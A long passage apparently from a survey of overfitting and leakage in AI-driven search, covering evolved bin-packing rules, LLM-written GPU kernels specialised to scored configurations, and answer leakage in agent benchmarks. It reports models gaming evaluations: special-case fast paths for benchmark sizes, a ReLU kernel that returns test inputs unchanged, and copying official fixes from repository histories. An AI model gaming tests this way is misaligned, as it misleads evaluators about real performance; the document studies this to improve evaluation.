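The criticism is convincing about c14's readability and the choice of baseline, but less so about the FunSearch paper as a whole, whose claim about established open problems rests on cap sets, where the new result is fully verified. Herrmann and Pallez also concede that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs. They found the two thresholds by studying what c12 and c14 do, which is roughly how Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected researchers to use such programs.

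A specialist rule can also be what a user needs. A warehouse that receives the same mix of sizes every day loses nothing if its packing rule would fail on a list of identical items. With 10,000 items from the original Weibull distribution, c14 uses about 140 fewer bins than best fit, which uses roughly 4,200. Sim and colleagues accept that specialists and generalists will always involve a trade-off, but want researchers to weigh it against the resources the search uses. When the distribution is known, the evolved rules should be compared with a simple rule tuned to the same distribution, and they have no advantage over it on these two distributions.

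### Changes in length and capacity

Liu and colleagues used Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) to evolve their rule on the same kind of lists as c14. EoH stores a plain-language description with each program and has the language model revise both. The best rule scored 0.993 on the five search lists, an excess of about 0.7%. Its excess was 0.80% on five randomly generated test lists of the same kind, so searching through 2,000 candidates had produced little overfitting.

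They also tested variants of the system that used fewer kinds of prompts, and one variant that evolved code without descriptions. The next table shows the excess of each variant's best rule on Weibull lists, with five lists per column.

| Rule | 5,000 items, capacity 100 | 1,000 items, capacity 100 | 10,000 items, capacity 100 | 5,000 items, capacity 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 4.08% | 4.87% | 4.09% | 3.91% |
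| c14 | 0.80% | 3.78% | 0.33% | 1.47% |
| EoH, all five prompts | 0.80% | 2.24% | 0.61% | 0.78% |
| EoH, two prompts | 0.97% | 4.28% | 0.56% | 1.36% |
| EoH, one prompt | 0.99% | 4.13% | 0.60% | 55.48% |
| Code only | 3.23% | 148.63% | 24.55% | 12.53% |

The variants with one and two prompts perform almost equally on the kind of list used in the search and on shorter and longer lists, but at a capacity of 500, one has an excess of 1.36% and the other 55.48%. Testing on more lists of the original kind would not have exposed this difference. The code-only rule is much better at the length it was evolved on than at a fifth or twice that length. Liu and colleagues do not explain why, and the result is hard to reconcile with the tests by Sim and colleagues, in which a code-only rule from the same paper ranked fourth overall and did best on the million-item Weibull lists.

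With 1,000 items and a capacity of 500, c14 did worse than even best fit, with 6.75% excess bins compared with 4.50%. Its excess again seems to be a nearly fixed number of bins, this time about 25, which is a much larger share of the bins needed for 1,000 items than of the 1,700 or so needed for 5,000.

The full EoH rule had an excess of only 2.13% on the same short lists, so a rule found by searching on a single length and capacity doesn't always fail on others. But these were all Weibull lists, and the EoH rule never had the lowest excess on the more varied datasets of Sim and colleagues.

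Later systems with similar results on the original kind of list can also produce rules that transfer very differently. *HiFo-Prompt* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) ran several systems three times each with the same language model. Rules from ReEvo, which has the model write reflections on earlier candidates, had an average excess of 0.78% at the original capacity of 100 and 4.47% at a capacity of 300, worse than best fit's 3.83%. Rules from the paper's own system had an average excess of 0.69% at capacity 100 and 0.66% at capacity 300.

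Some published improvements on these benchmarks are not held-out results. *QUBE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an excess of 1.79% on OR3, compared with FunSearch's 3.11%. But the QUBE search ran on the OR lists themselves, whereas FunSearch had used separate ones. The 1.79% is therefore a visible score, and it is the best of ten runs that averaged 2.76%. The paper also reports a rerun of FunSearch under the same conditions, which reached 3.02%, with an average of 3.07%. Comparing the two systems under these conditions is a fairer test of how well they optimize a score, but it doesn't show how their heuristics would perform on new lists.

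### Searching for difficult lists during evolution

A search can also change its evaluator instances as it goes along. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, describe a system that looks for lists on which the current best rule does badly and adds them to the evaluation. Ideally, the search would find the rule $h^*$ with the best worst-case score on lists similar to the original ones:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \min_{s' \in B_\varepsilon(S)} \text{score}(h, s').$$

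Here $S$ is the original set of five Weibull lists, and $B_\varepsilon(S)$ contains every list whose description differs from that of an original list by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. The system approximates this goal in four steps:

1. A language model evolves packing rules, and the system scores them on the current set of lists.
2. Every five generations, an evolutionary search that does not use a language model creates new distributions of item sizes. It modifies the average original distribution by mixing in nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items, mostly large items or two peaks.
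3. If a new distribution is too far from the nearest original one, the system moves it back to a distance of $\varepsilon$.
4. The list on which the current best rule does worst joins the set, and the system scores all the rules again.

The system ranks rules by their average score, because ranking by the worst score can depend too much on a single unusual list.

The tests covered 60 datasets, combining five distributions of item sizes, three list lengths and four bin capacities. None of the distributions was Weibull. The next table shows the excess for 5,000 items and a capacity of 200. EoH-S is a version of EoH that evolves a set of complementary rules on 128 varied lists, and the comparison uses its top rule.

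| Rule | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 1.72% | 2.80% | 1.91% | 0.30% | 3.01% | 1.95% |
| EoH | 5.18% | 6.31% | 1.32% | 5.30% | 5.77% | 4.78% |
| ReEvo | 5.47% | 6.54% | 0.71% | 3.01% | 3.22% | 3.79% |
| EoH-S | 2.32% | 3.01% | 1.33% | 0.44% | 2.04% | 1.83% |
| RAISE, $\varepsilon=0.002$ | 1.95% | 2.91% | 1.25% | 0.31% | 1.92% | 1.67% |

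EoH and ReEvo did much worse than best fit on average, as the results of Sim and colleagues suggest. Both beat best fit on lognormal sizes, though, so a shift doesn't always remove an evolved rule's advantage. Across all 60 datasets, the RAISE rule had an average excess of 1.95%, compared with 3.60% for the same system without the search for difficult lists. This is good evidence that more varied evaluator instances reduce specialization.

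The advantage over best fit is much smaller. Best fit averaged 2.10% over the 60 datasets and won in three of the four settings with 1,000 items. The lead also depends on $\varepsilon$. Liu and colleagues tried three other values, which averaged 1.93%, 2.02% and 2.86% in the setting shown above. All three were worse than EoH-S, and two were worse than best fit. The four values were compared on these same test sets, so the result for 0.002 may be somewhat inflated by selection.

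The paper's headline claim that existing methods degrade by up to 19 times under a shift comes from comparing two systems on the same shifted data. On exponential sizes, the EoH rule had an excess of 5.30%, and the RAISE rule with $\varepsilon=0.005$ had 0.27%. The 19-fold figure does not measure how much worse the EoH rule did on exponential sizes than on Weibull lists.

It is also unclear how much the limit on distance matters. When Liu and colleagues removed the check that keeps new lists near the original ones, the average excess over all 60 datasets hardly changed, at 2.01%. When they removed only the step that moves distant distributions back, the excess rose to 5.96%, worse than with no search for difficult lists. Both changes should admit more distant lists, so it is puzzling that only the second raised the excess. Random differences between searches may partly explain this.

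Specialization was much milder on another problem in the same paper, in which a rule assigns jobs with random processing times to machines as they arrive one by one. The ordinary search, EoH, again used only five instances from a single distribution, but this time its rule kept a clear lead over the classical ones. On shifted distributions with ten machines, its schedules had an average normalized length of 1.228, compared with 1.356 for the best classical rule and 1.227 for the RAISE rule.

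## Programs tuned to the configurations they are measured on

The evolved packing rules could specialize only through their formulas and constants. A GPU program can also read the size and parameters of its problem and run different code for each case. Gallego measured how often an automated search produces programs that are fast on the scored configurations but not on an unscored one.

### The search and its two speedups

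The study covers 22 tasks written in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) had introduced ten of them, which come from scientific computing and include heat flow and Fourier transforms. The other 12 are cryptographic calculations. Each task has a correct starting program, three measured configurations and one held-out configuration. A configuration sets the problem size, parameters such as a modulus, and sometimes the distribution of the input data.

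Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on the tasks separately, usually for 10 to 15 rounds. Each round tested one challenger program against the current best. The model then received any error messages, the speed and correctness on each measured configuration, and the code of the current best. Its instructions explained the score and required the program to read its parameters at run time.

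For a program $p$ and a configuration $x$, let $f(p,x)$ be the program's speed as a fraction of the most the hardware could achieve. Let $\chi(p,x)$ be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. The score is the geometric mean over the three measured configurations, and a single wrong output makes it zero:

$$S(p) = \big(f(p,x_1)\,f(p,x_2)\,f(p,x_3)\big)^{1/3}\;\chi(p,x_1)\,\chi(p,x_2)\,\chi(p,x_3).$$

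After the search, Gallego scored the final program on the held-out configuration $x^*$, which had never entered the feedback:

$$\Phi(p) = f(p,x^*)\,\chi(p,x^*).$$

If $p_0$ is the starting program and $p_K$ the final one, the two speedups are

$$\text{measured speedup} = \frac{S(p_K)}{S(p_0)}, \qquad \text{held-out speedup} = \frac{\Phi(p_K)}{\Phi(p_0)}.$$

A speedup of 2 means twice as fast as the starting program, and 0.5 means half as fast. The measured speedup is the geometric mean over three configurations, so a program that runs twice as fast on one of them and at the same speed on the other two has a measured speedup of $2^{1/3}$, or about 1.26.

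A search counted as a win if the measured speedup was at least 1.05. The win transferred if the final program was also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting program on the held-out configuration. Of 65 completed searches, 53 were wins. Of these, 37 transferred and 16 (30%) did not.

Many of the speedups transferred fully to other configurations. For a sum over points on an elliptic curve, Opus wrote a program with a speedup of 2.70 on the measured curve and 2.71 on a different one. The program read the modulus from its input and had no special cases. But the threshold for counting a speedup as transferred was low, and a program whose speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18 also met it.

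Of the 16 failures, ten were slower than the starting program on the held-out configuration, two gave wrong answers and four were about equally fast. Gallego sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example | Measured speedup | Held-out speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned for the measured case, with correct but neglected code for others | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers from code that no measured configuration runs | 2 | Lookup proof, Gemini | 36.5 | Wrong output |
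| A strategy suited to the measured data or sizes | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room for a gain on the held-out configuration | 2 | Number-theoretic transform, Gemini | 1.40 | 1.01 |

### Fast paths for the measured case

Sumcheck is a step in some zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The program adds up products of $d$ functions, and $d$ was 2 in every measured configuration. In the fourth round, Opus added separate code for $d=2$ that needs only three multiplications per pair of entries. A general loop handled all other values of $d$, and Opus had no reason to improve it. On the held-out configuration, which had $d=3$ and used arithmetic with a different prime, the program was 10% slower than the one Opus started from.

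GPT-5.5 reached a speedup of 10.1 on the measured configuration of the same task and 4.28 on the held-out configuration. A large gain on the measured configuration therefore did not require neglecting the others.

Code for unmeasured configurations can be much slower than the code it replaces. In a Fourier transform task measured on cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128, GPT-5.5 wrote a fast routine for each of those lengths. For any other length, its program used the textbook formula, which takes on the order of $N^2$ operations for $N$ values, while the starting program needed only about $N\log N$. At the held-out length of 256, GPT-5.5's program therefore did about 32 times as much arithmetic. It ran 2.95 times as fast as the original on the measured sizes and 0.23 times as fast on the held-out one.

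In three searches, Gallego went back and scored each successive best program on the held-out configuration. The measured and held-out scores moved together until a specialized program became the current best. After that, the measured score kept rising, while the held-out result was either worse than the starting program's or incorrect.

### Wrong answers in code that never ran

A neglected branch can also contain a bug that the search cannot detect. In a proof that values appear in a lookup table, all measured configurations used one prime, and Gemini wrote separate code for a second, using a constant that was off by 5 in about nine billion. That code never ran during the search, so the program kept its measured speedup of 36.5, and the error appeared only when the held-out configuration used the second prime. GPT-5.5 computed the constant correctly, and its program had a speedup of 46.0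 on the measured configurations and 27.2 on the held-out one.

Opus made a similar mistake in a program that draws random samples from a multidimensional distribution. It wrote versions for the three measured values, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and used the 32-dimension version for every other number. With 24 dimensions, the program processed 32 entries when the data had only 24, and the spread of its samples was far from correct. GPT-5.5 also included a version for 24 dimensions and a general one for any other number. Its program was 18.6 times as fast as the original on the held-out configuration.

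### Specialization without a branch

The sharpest slowdown in the cryptographic tasks came in a task on a form of multiplication without carrying. Opus rewrote a shared subroutine to use a small lookup table for each thread, one of the many copies of a program that a GPU runs in parallel. In the measured configurations, each thread contains three copies of the subroutine, and the program ran 2.10 times as fast as the original. The held-out configuration needs 15 copies, whose tables no longer fit in the GPU's fastest storage, and the program ran at 0.34 times the original speed. The new subroutine is correct and does not check which configuration it is running in, so searching the code for special cases would not have exposed the problem. In ten rounds of written reasoning, Opus never mentioned the held-out configuration.

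In the bucket-sum task, only the data changes between the search and the held-out test. The program adds curve points into buckets chosen by random numbers. During the search these numbers were uniform, so each bucket received few points, and Gemini's program used one thread per bucket to add the points one after another. In the held-out data, one bucket received about 38% of the points. One thread then had a long queue while most of the others had little to do, and the speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02. Opus's program instead used lists just long enough for uniform data, with a slow backup for overflows, and its speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18.

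A program can show a speedup in the geometric mean even if it is faster on only one of the measured configurations. For a magnetism simulation, Opus wrote a program that was about 4% slower than the original on the two larger grids, but its overall measured speedup was 1.13. This implies a gain of almost 60% on the smallest grid.

Two failures were benign. Gemini sped up a number-theoretic transform, the integer counterpart of a Fourier transform, by a factor of 1.40 on the measured sizes. At the held-out size, the old and new programs both spent their time waiting for memory, so faster arithmetic could not help. In the other case, a wave simulation, both programs already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit.

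Whether these failures count as overfitting or specialization depends on the range of configurations the program should handle. In two simulations, the side length of the held-out grid fell between measured ones, at 192 between 128 and 256 in one and at 1,536 between 1,024 and 2,048 in the other. GPT-5.5 wrote special code for measured sizes in both, which is close to overfitting in the narrow sense because the held-out grid is another instance of the same kind. A new prime or a skewed distribution is a shift from the measured configurations, so worse performance there counts as specialization. Three evaluator instances are too few to tell the two apart from the measured scores.

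### Descriptions that disclosed the held-out configuration

Three of the 12 cryptographic task descriptions mistakenly revealed the held-out configuration. One gave the modulus as "3329 or 8380417", although the search measured programs only on the first. GPT-5.5 wrote separate code for each modulus, and its program passed with a held-out speedup of 4.08. In four searches on these tasks, the winning program had a branch written for the disclosed configuration, and all four are among the 37 transfers.

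The 30% figure therefore understates how often the search produced programs tuned to particular known configurations. Leaving out the two benign failures and adding these four passes gives 18 of 53 wins, or 34%. This count still omits programs that recognized several parameter values but handled all of them well, which is harmless.

Gallego then reran the three tasks with each model, once with the original description and once with the disclosure removed. The next table gives the held-out speedups, including those from the first experiment. An asterisk marks a program with a dedicated branch for the held-out configuration.

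| Task | Model | First run, disclosed | Rerun, disclosed | Rerun, disclosure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak hashing | Opus | 9.85 | 14.03 | 15.95 |
| Keccak hashing | Gemini | 15.7* | 14.30* | 11.01 |
| Keccak hashing | GPT-5.5 | 11.0 | 10.49* | 10.53 |
| Kyber transform | Opus | 2.21 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Kyber transform | Gemini | 3.96 | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| Kyber transform | GPT-5.5 | 4.08* | 2.31* | 0.68 |
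| Hash chains | Opus | 17.5 | 17.43 | 16.82 |
| Hash chains | Gemini | 16.3* | 16.33* | 20.32 |
| Hash chains | GPT-5.5 | 15.4* | 20.90 | 20.79* |

All four branches found in the reruns with disclosure were absent from the reruns without it. The one remaining possible exception involves hash chains with 32-byte values, but GPT-5.5 could know this standard width from public specifications, and the program also handled other widths well. The reruns are good evidence that the models used what the descriptions disclosed.

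The evidence about speed is weaker. Gallego emphasizes the Kyber transform, part of a modern encryption standard, where GPT-5.5's result fell from 2.31 to 0.68 when the description no longer disclosed the second modulus. The disclosed branch may have hidden a failure to generalize, but the other two models did better on that task without the disclosure. Their results had also changed between the first run and a rerun with the same description, from 3.96 to 0.54 for Gemini and from 2.21 to a wrong output for Opus. Because results vary this much between identical runs, one pair of runs cannot show that removing the disclosure caused GPT-5.5's drop. Overall, seven of nine programs passed with the disclosure and eight of nine without it.

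The Keccak and hash-chain results also show that programs often did not need a branch for the disclosed case. Gemini wrote programs that had no such branch and ran 11 and 20 times as fast as the originals on the held-out configurations. The four passes with dedicated branches should therefore not be counted as hidden failures.

### Specializing without instructions to cheat

Nobody told the models to exploit the test, but remarks by some of them show that they had identified the measured cases. In its response, Opus described the code for $d=2$ as a fast path for "the benchmark case". GPT-5.5 justified a special case for a grid of side 256 by noting that "the benchmark sizes are already known". These remarks are not evidence of an attempt to mislead anyone. Opus disclosed its fast path, and in the multiplication task, the written reasoning contains no sign that the model had considered the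 other case.

Tuning a program to expected input sizes is also normal engineering. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) describes an AI-written contest program that selects the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens in a text. If a text has no more than 2,048 tokens, the program skips the scoring and selects them all, which is always correct. This shortcut applied to 69 of the 128 contest workloads. The program was 477 to 5,366 times as fast as the reference on those workloads and 107 to 756 times as fast on the rest. Someone who processes only longer texts would therefore get a much smaller speedup than the contest average.

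Gallego's task descriptions required the program to work with any parameters it received, and the sumcheck description also prohibited fixing parameter values in advance. Opus complied with the letter of this rule, since its program reads $d$ at run time and only then chooses the fast path. The instructions did not require all cases to be equally fast, and speed outside the three measured configurations did not count toward the score.

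Gallego attributes the behavior to selection pressure alone, but the experiment does not separate the effect of selection from that of the prompt. The models knew the scoring formula and saw the results for each measured configuration, and no comparison group wrote programs without repeated selection.

A model can recognize a test configuration without a long search. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models for GPU programs without giving them any feedback, and kept the fastest correct program from five attempts. One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked whether the input had the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the output was correct, and the program appeared to be 374 times as fast as the standard version.

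*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found that models adapted their programs little to the input size when they knew it but had no measurements to learn from. Across ten input sizes, up to 78% of the matrix multiplication programs used one of three values for a key setting. These fixed choices made programs up to 1.76 times slower than the best setting for the size. Feedback probably makes specialization more common, even if specialization does not always require it.

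### How reliable the 30% is

The study has one author and used one type of chip, an Apple M1 Pro. Each combination of task and model had one search and one held-out configuration. Treating the 53 wins as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 44% for the failure rate. The true uncertainty is larger, because the three models worked on the same tasks and the choice of held-out configuration affects the result.

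Gallego repeated three of the Opus searches. The hash-chain program transferred again. The multiplication speedup did not recur, and all ten new candidates were slower than the starting program. In sumcheck, the speedup was 5.3 on the measured configurations and again about 0.9 on the held-out one, but this time the program had no branch for $d=2$. Instead, Opus had improved the arithmetic for the measured prime and left the code for the other prime unchanged. Gallego concludes that the gap comes from the task and the selection pressure, whatever form it takes in a particular run. One repeated failure is weak evidence for that, and the Kyber results show that the same model can pass in one run and fail in the next.

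Some of the smaller slowdowns may be measurement error. On the heat-flow task in *Metal-Sci*, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 beat the starting program, so the final program was the original. Its held-out speedup should have been 1, but Gallego measured 0.86 and 0.82. The two failures in the magnetism simulation had held-out speedups of 0.94 and 0.88, which are no further from 1 than these, and their measured gains were also small. An error of this size cannot explain the drop from 2.95 to 0.23 in the Fourier transform. The score was more stable in the cryptographic suite, where repeated timings varied by less than 1% for three of four programs and by about 10% for the fourth.

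The classification also involves judgment. A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned the causes, and the author reviewed them. A second model graded 21 cases without seeing the first grades and agreed on 15. Most disagreements were about borderline cases, such as programs that have no explicit branch and could be either tuned to a configuration or merely suited to its statistics. Others can check each case using the published code and measurements.

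No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. Zhang and colleagues provide independent evidence that the behavior occurs on Nvidia hardware, but their data suggest that blatant cases are rare under stricter tests. They reran programs on inputs with larger, smaller or negative values. Among the 453 programs that passed and were still faster than the standard version, two language models and a manual review found four that exploited the test data. They kept the input dimensions fixed because they consider tuning to them legitimate, so they did not look for the most common failure in Gallego's study.

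*CompoundingKernel* (2026) comes closer to a test on new sizes. Its agents, all using Claude Opus 5.5, optimized programs for 235 tasks on an Nvidia GPU. During the search, separate software reran most programs that set a new best on additional sizes and extreme input values, and 95.9% of these passed. The check covered only correctness, however. All nine of Gallego's fast-path failures gave correct answers on the held-out configuration, so a similar check would have missed them.

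One case from that project suggests that wider checks need not limit the final speed. An early program for part of an attention calculation ran 5.73 times as fast as the baseline and passed the official tests, but its rounding errors were too large on other sizes. Fixing this reduced the speedup to 4.17 times. The search continued from the corrected program and eventually reached 15.20 times.

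## Leakage of held-out data

A held-out score exposes overfitting only if no information about the held-out data has reached the solution. If some has leaked, the held-out score rises with the visible score, and the gap between them can be zero even for a solution that has learned nothing.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in security research with language models, measured this rise. The researchers trained models to recognize vulnerable code and mixed 20% to 100% of the test set into the training data. Leaking 20% raised the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flaws found with the share of correct alarms, by 0.08 to 0.11. The score rose almost linearly with the leaked share. This is what one would expect from memorization. If a model is right on a fraction $a$ of unseen examples and memorizes a fraction $q$ of the test set, its test accuracy is

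$$a + q(1-a).$$

A model that is right 60% of the time would score 68% if 20% of the test examples leaked and it answered all of those correctly. If only test examples leak, the test score can exceed the validation score, which looks like good generalization.

Leaking validation data does less harm than leaking test data, because comparison with an intact test set can still show that the validation score is inflated. Agents on MLE-bench never receive the test labels, so mistakes in their own code usually inflate only the validation score. An agent that receives a complete dataset and creates its own test split can also leak test data and corrupt the final result.

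### Errors in the agent's own code

A common mistake is to select features before splitting the data. Suppose a dataset has 100 rows, each with a label and 10,000 features, all set by independent coin flips. No model can be right on more than half of new rows on average. A script finds the feature that agrees with the label most often across all 100 rows, then tests it on 20 of those rows chosen at random.

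A given feature agrees with the label on 50 of the 100 rows on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 10,000 features agrees on about 69. If the script picks this feature using all 100 rows and splits the data afterward, the feature is right on about 69% of both the training and test rows, because both were used to select it. If the script splits first and picks the feature using only the 80 training rows, the best feature agrees with the label on about 57 of them, or 71%, but on only half of the test rows on average.

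Combining features increases the spurious accuracy. Each of the 101 best features agrees with the label on about 63% of the rows, but their majority vote is right on more than 99%. The next table gives the expected accuracies.

| Method | Training rows | Test rows | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feature, selected on all rows | 69% | 69% | 50% |
| Best feature, selected on training rows | 71% | 50% | 50% |
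| Vote of 101 features, selected on all rows | over 99% | over 99% | 50% |
| Vote of 101 features, selected on training rows | over 99% | 50% | 50% |

Shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole script, including the feature selection, can detect this error. Test accuracy should fall to chance, but a script that selects features using all rows will still reach 69% or more.

Shuffling the labels doesn't detect every leak. If several scans of one patient end up on both sides of a random split, a model can recognize the patient instead of the disease. Shuffling gives those scans unrelated labels, so the advantage disappears and the test shows no leak. Searching across the split can reveal exact or close copies, and assigning each patient to only one side prevents the patient leak.

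Shuffling also misses features that encode the answer, such as a column listing drugs prescribed after the diagnosis. A single feature that predicts the label almost perfectly is a warning sign, and someone has to check whether its value would be known when the prediction is made.

With time series, a random split lets a model train on events that happened after those it has to predict. For an MLE-bench competition on recommending clothes, Chan and colleagues avoided this by using the last seven days of the original training data as the new test set. An agent that validates on randomly chosen purchases from the remaining period would still get an inflated visible score. Comparing that score with one from a split by date shows how large the inflation is.

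Preprocessing can leak information without using any labels. In an example from *MLE-STAR* (2025), which describes an agent for Kaggle competitions, a generated script filled in missing ages and expenses with medians computed over the merged training and test rows. A median over thousands of rows reveals little about any one of them, so this error usually distorts a score much less than selecting features on all rows does.

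MLE-STAR's leakage checker works as follows:

1. Before a script runs, the system extracts the block of code that prepares the data.
2. A language model checks whether this block uses test data improperly.
3. If it does, the model writes a corrected block, which replaces the original.

MLE-STAR's leakage checker examines only one block of the script, which saves effort but can miss a leak elsewhere. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR won medals in 43.9% of attempts on MLE-bench Lite, compared with 25.8% for AIDE. The two agents also differ in how they choose and combine models, so this comparison does not measure the checker's contribution.

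*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool for human programmers, a code-editor extension that checks notebooks for three problems: overlap between training and test data, preprocessing on all rows, and repeated testing on the same data (adaptive reuse). The extension can make a standard correction or use a language model to guide the programmer through one.

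Keeping the test labels outside the agent's environment, as the AIRA2 protocol does, stops a script from using them to select features. It does not help with duplicates or with features that encode the answer, because those are already in the data the agent receives.

### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent may also find the answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found 219 flaws. One recurring flaw is that the agent can reach a reference solution from its working environment. They also cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose reported score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, was 81.4%. The model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the projects' version histories. Without those answers, the score would be about 61%, although the model might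 have solved some of those problems without copying. Task descriptions can also leak information, and three of Gallego's disclosed the held-out configuration.

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, took unusually thorough precautions. Their benchmark asks language models to build software agents for business tasks such as checking invoices, then tests those agents on held-out cases. The main safeguards are:

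1. While the model is building its agent, it works with data that contain none of the records used in the evaluation.
2. It receives a shortened task description containing only approved fields. If a scan still finds a marker of evaluation material, the run stops.
3. When the building phase ends, the software shuts down the model's entire environment, including any programs still running in the background.
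4. Only then does it start the environment with the evaluation data.

The order of the last two steps matters because both environments use the same network address. In the reverse order, a leftover program could read the evaluation data from the address it was already using. One task, on customer records, deliberately uses the same database in both phases and holds back only the questions. Srivastava and colleagues consider this acceptable because the answers are totals that the agent has to compute, not labels stored in the database.

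### Answers found by web search

MLE-bench forbids agents from viewing other people's solutions online, which matters because many of the test answers are public. Chan and colleagues took most of their new test sets from training data that Kaggle had already published with labels. For at least four other competitions, they used original test labels that had since become available. An agent with unrestricted internet access could therefore find the answers as well as the winning methods. Even a legitimate search, such as the one MLE-STAR begins with to find effective models for the task, could return a winner's description of the same competition.

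The best measurements of this problem are of question-answering agents. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six medical benchmarks and distinguished three kinds of leakage. Search results can point to a page associated with the benchmark, a visited page can contain the question or its source without the answer, or a visited page can contain both the question and the answer.

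The main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches the researchers could inspect. The next table compares its accuracy with and without web search. The last column estimates how many percentage points the leaked answers added, assuming that without the leaks, the agent's accuracy on the affected questions would have matched its accuracy on the whole set without search.

| Benchmark | Questions with leaked answers | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Estimated effect of leaked answers |
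|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 0.2 |
| MMLU, medical | 42 of 544 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 0.4 |
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 5.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, subset | 3 of 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 1.7 |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 0.5 |

By this estimate, leaked answers account for about a third of the benefit of search on MedMCQA and less than a fifth on the other five benchmarks. The true shares may be somewhat larger, because the detector misses some leaks. On Medbullets, it found 83.3% of the leaked answers that human annotators identified, with no false positives. On MedQA, 94.85% of its detections were correct.

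Wang and colleagues report accuracy inflation of up to 4% on the Humanity's Last Exam subset. This matches the difference between the agent's overall accuracy (24.8%) and its accuracy on questions whose search results included no benchmark-related pages (20.8%). The comparison assumes that questions with and without such pages are equally difficult. The agent correctly answered 16 of 77 questions without them and 21 of 72 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It found leaked answers to three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two percentage points. On MedQA and MedMCQA, accuracy was lower when the search results included benchmark-related pages.

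Finding an answer often changed the agent's response quickly. On MedQA, its tentative answer was correct in 8% of cases just before the leak and in 90% just after. Part of this jump comes from the scoring, which counts a step without a tentative answer as wrong.

Frequent leakage doesn't always raise the score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it. Restricting an agent to selected sources doesn't always prevent leakage. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search mainly curated sources such as medical articles, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from such articles.

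These figures don't apply directly to machine-learning agents. A leaked multiple-choice answer is immediately useful, while an agent that finds a winning Kaggle solution still has to adapt and run it within the time limit. Wang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same closed collection of sources and publishing every query and visited page.

### Benchmarks memorized in training

A language model may also have learned the answers during training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an example from HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems. The researchers gave a model three worked examples and problem 66, which asks for the sum of the character codes of the capital letters in a text. The model solved it and then continued with problem 67, a puzzle about counting apples and oranges, which was not in the prompt. Letting a model continue past its answer is a simple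 check for memorization. It shows that the model has seen the benchmark, but not how much this raised its score.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues ran several checks on MLE-bench, first testing whether GPT-4o did better on competitions that were more familiar to it. They measured familiarity as the average probability that its base model gave to each successive token of the competition page and the five most popular discussion posts, which often describe winning solutions. They found no correlation between familiarity and performance.

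They then rewrote all 75 competition descriptions, removing names and references to Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. Given the standard errors, the experiment could have missed a drop of about two points, or about a quarter of the model's medals. The model might also have recognized a competition from its data, which the new descriptions did not disguise.

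A plagiarism detector compared every medal-winning program with the top 50 public notebooks for its competition. It looks for shared sequences of code and ignores variable names, so renaming variables does not hide a copy. No program exceeded the 60% similarity threshold for closer review. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the detector could miss a model that reused a winner's strategy in entirely new code.

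In early experiments, GPT-4's base model reproduced several rows of Kaggle's Titanic dataset after seeing the first few, so memorization was possible in principle. MLE-bench therefore requires agents to produce predictions with a trained model rather than from their own knowledge. Chan and colleagues concluded that contamination had little effect on GPT-4o's results but gave no guarantee for later models. In later slides, they still called contamination "a worry".

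Agents have improved since those checks. The best agent in 2024 won medals in 16.9% of attempts, while *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports 70.2% on the same 75 competitions. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence about today's agents.

It is still unknown how much memorized solutions and strategies help. *AgentGA* (2026) tests an agent on public Kaggle competitions and acknowledges that the agent's language models may have seen full solutions in training. When two agents being compared use the same model, both have the same potential advantage, but one may exploit it better. The compression experiments have a similar weakness, since the reproducer's pretraining could include methods that suit the test data.

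Leakage also affects software benchmarks. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified because of contamination, and Anthropic excludes problems that show signs of memorization. *SWE Atlas* compares each successful code change with the official one. One measure is the number of added lines the two changes share, divided by the number of distinct added lines across both. The low similarity suggests that agents did not reproduce the official changes word for word.

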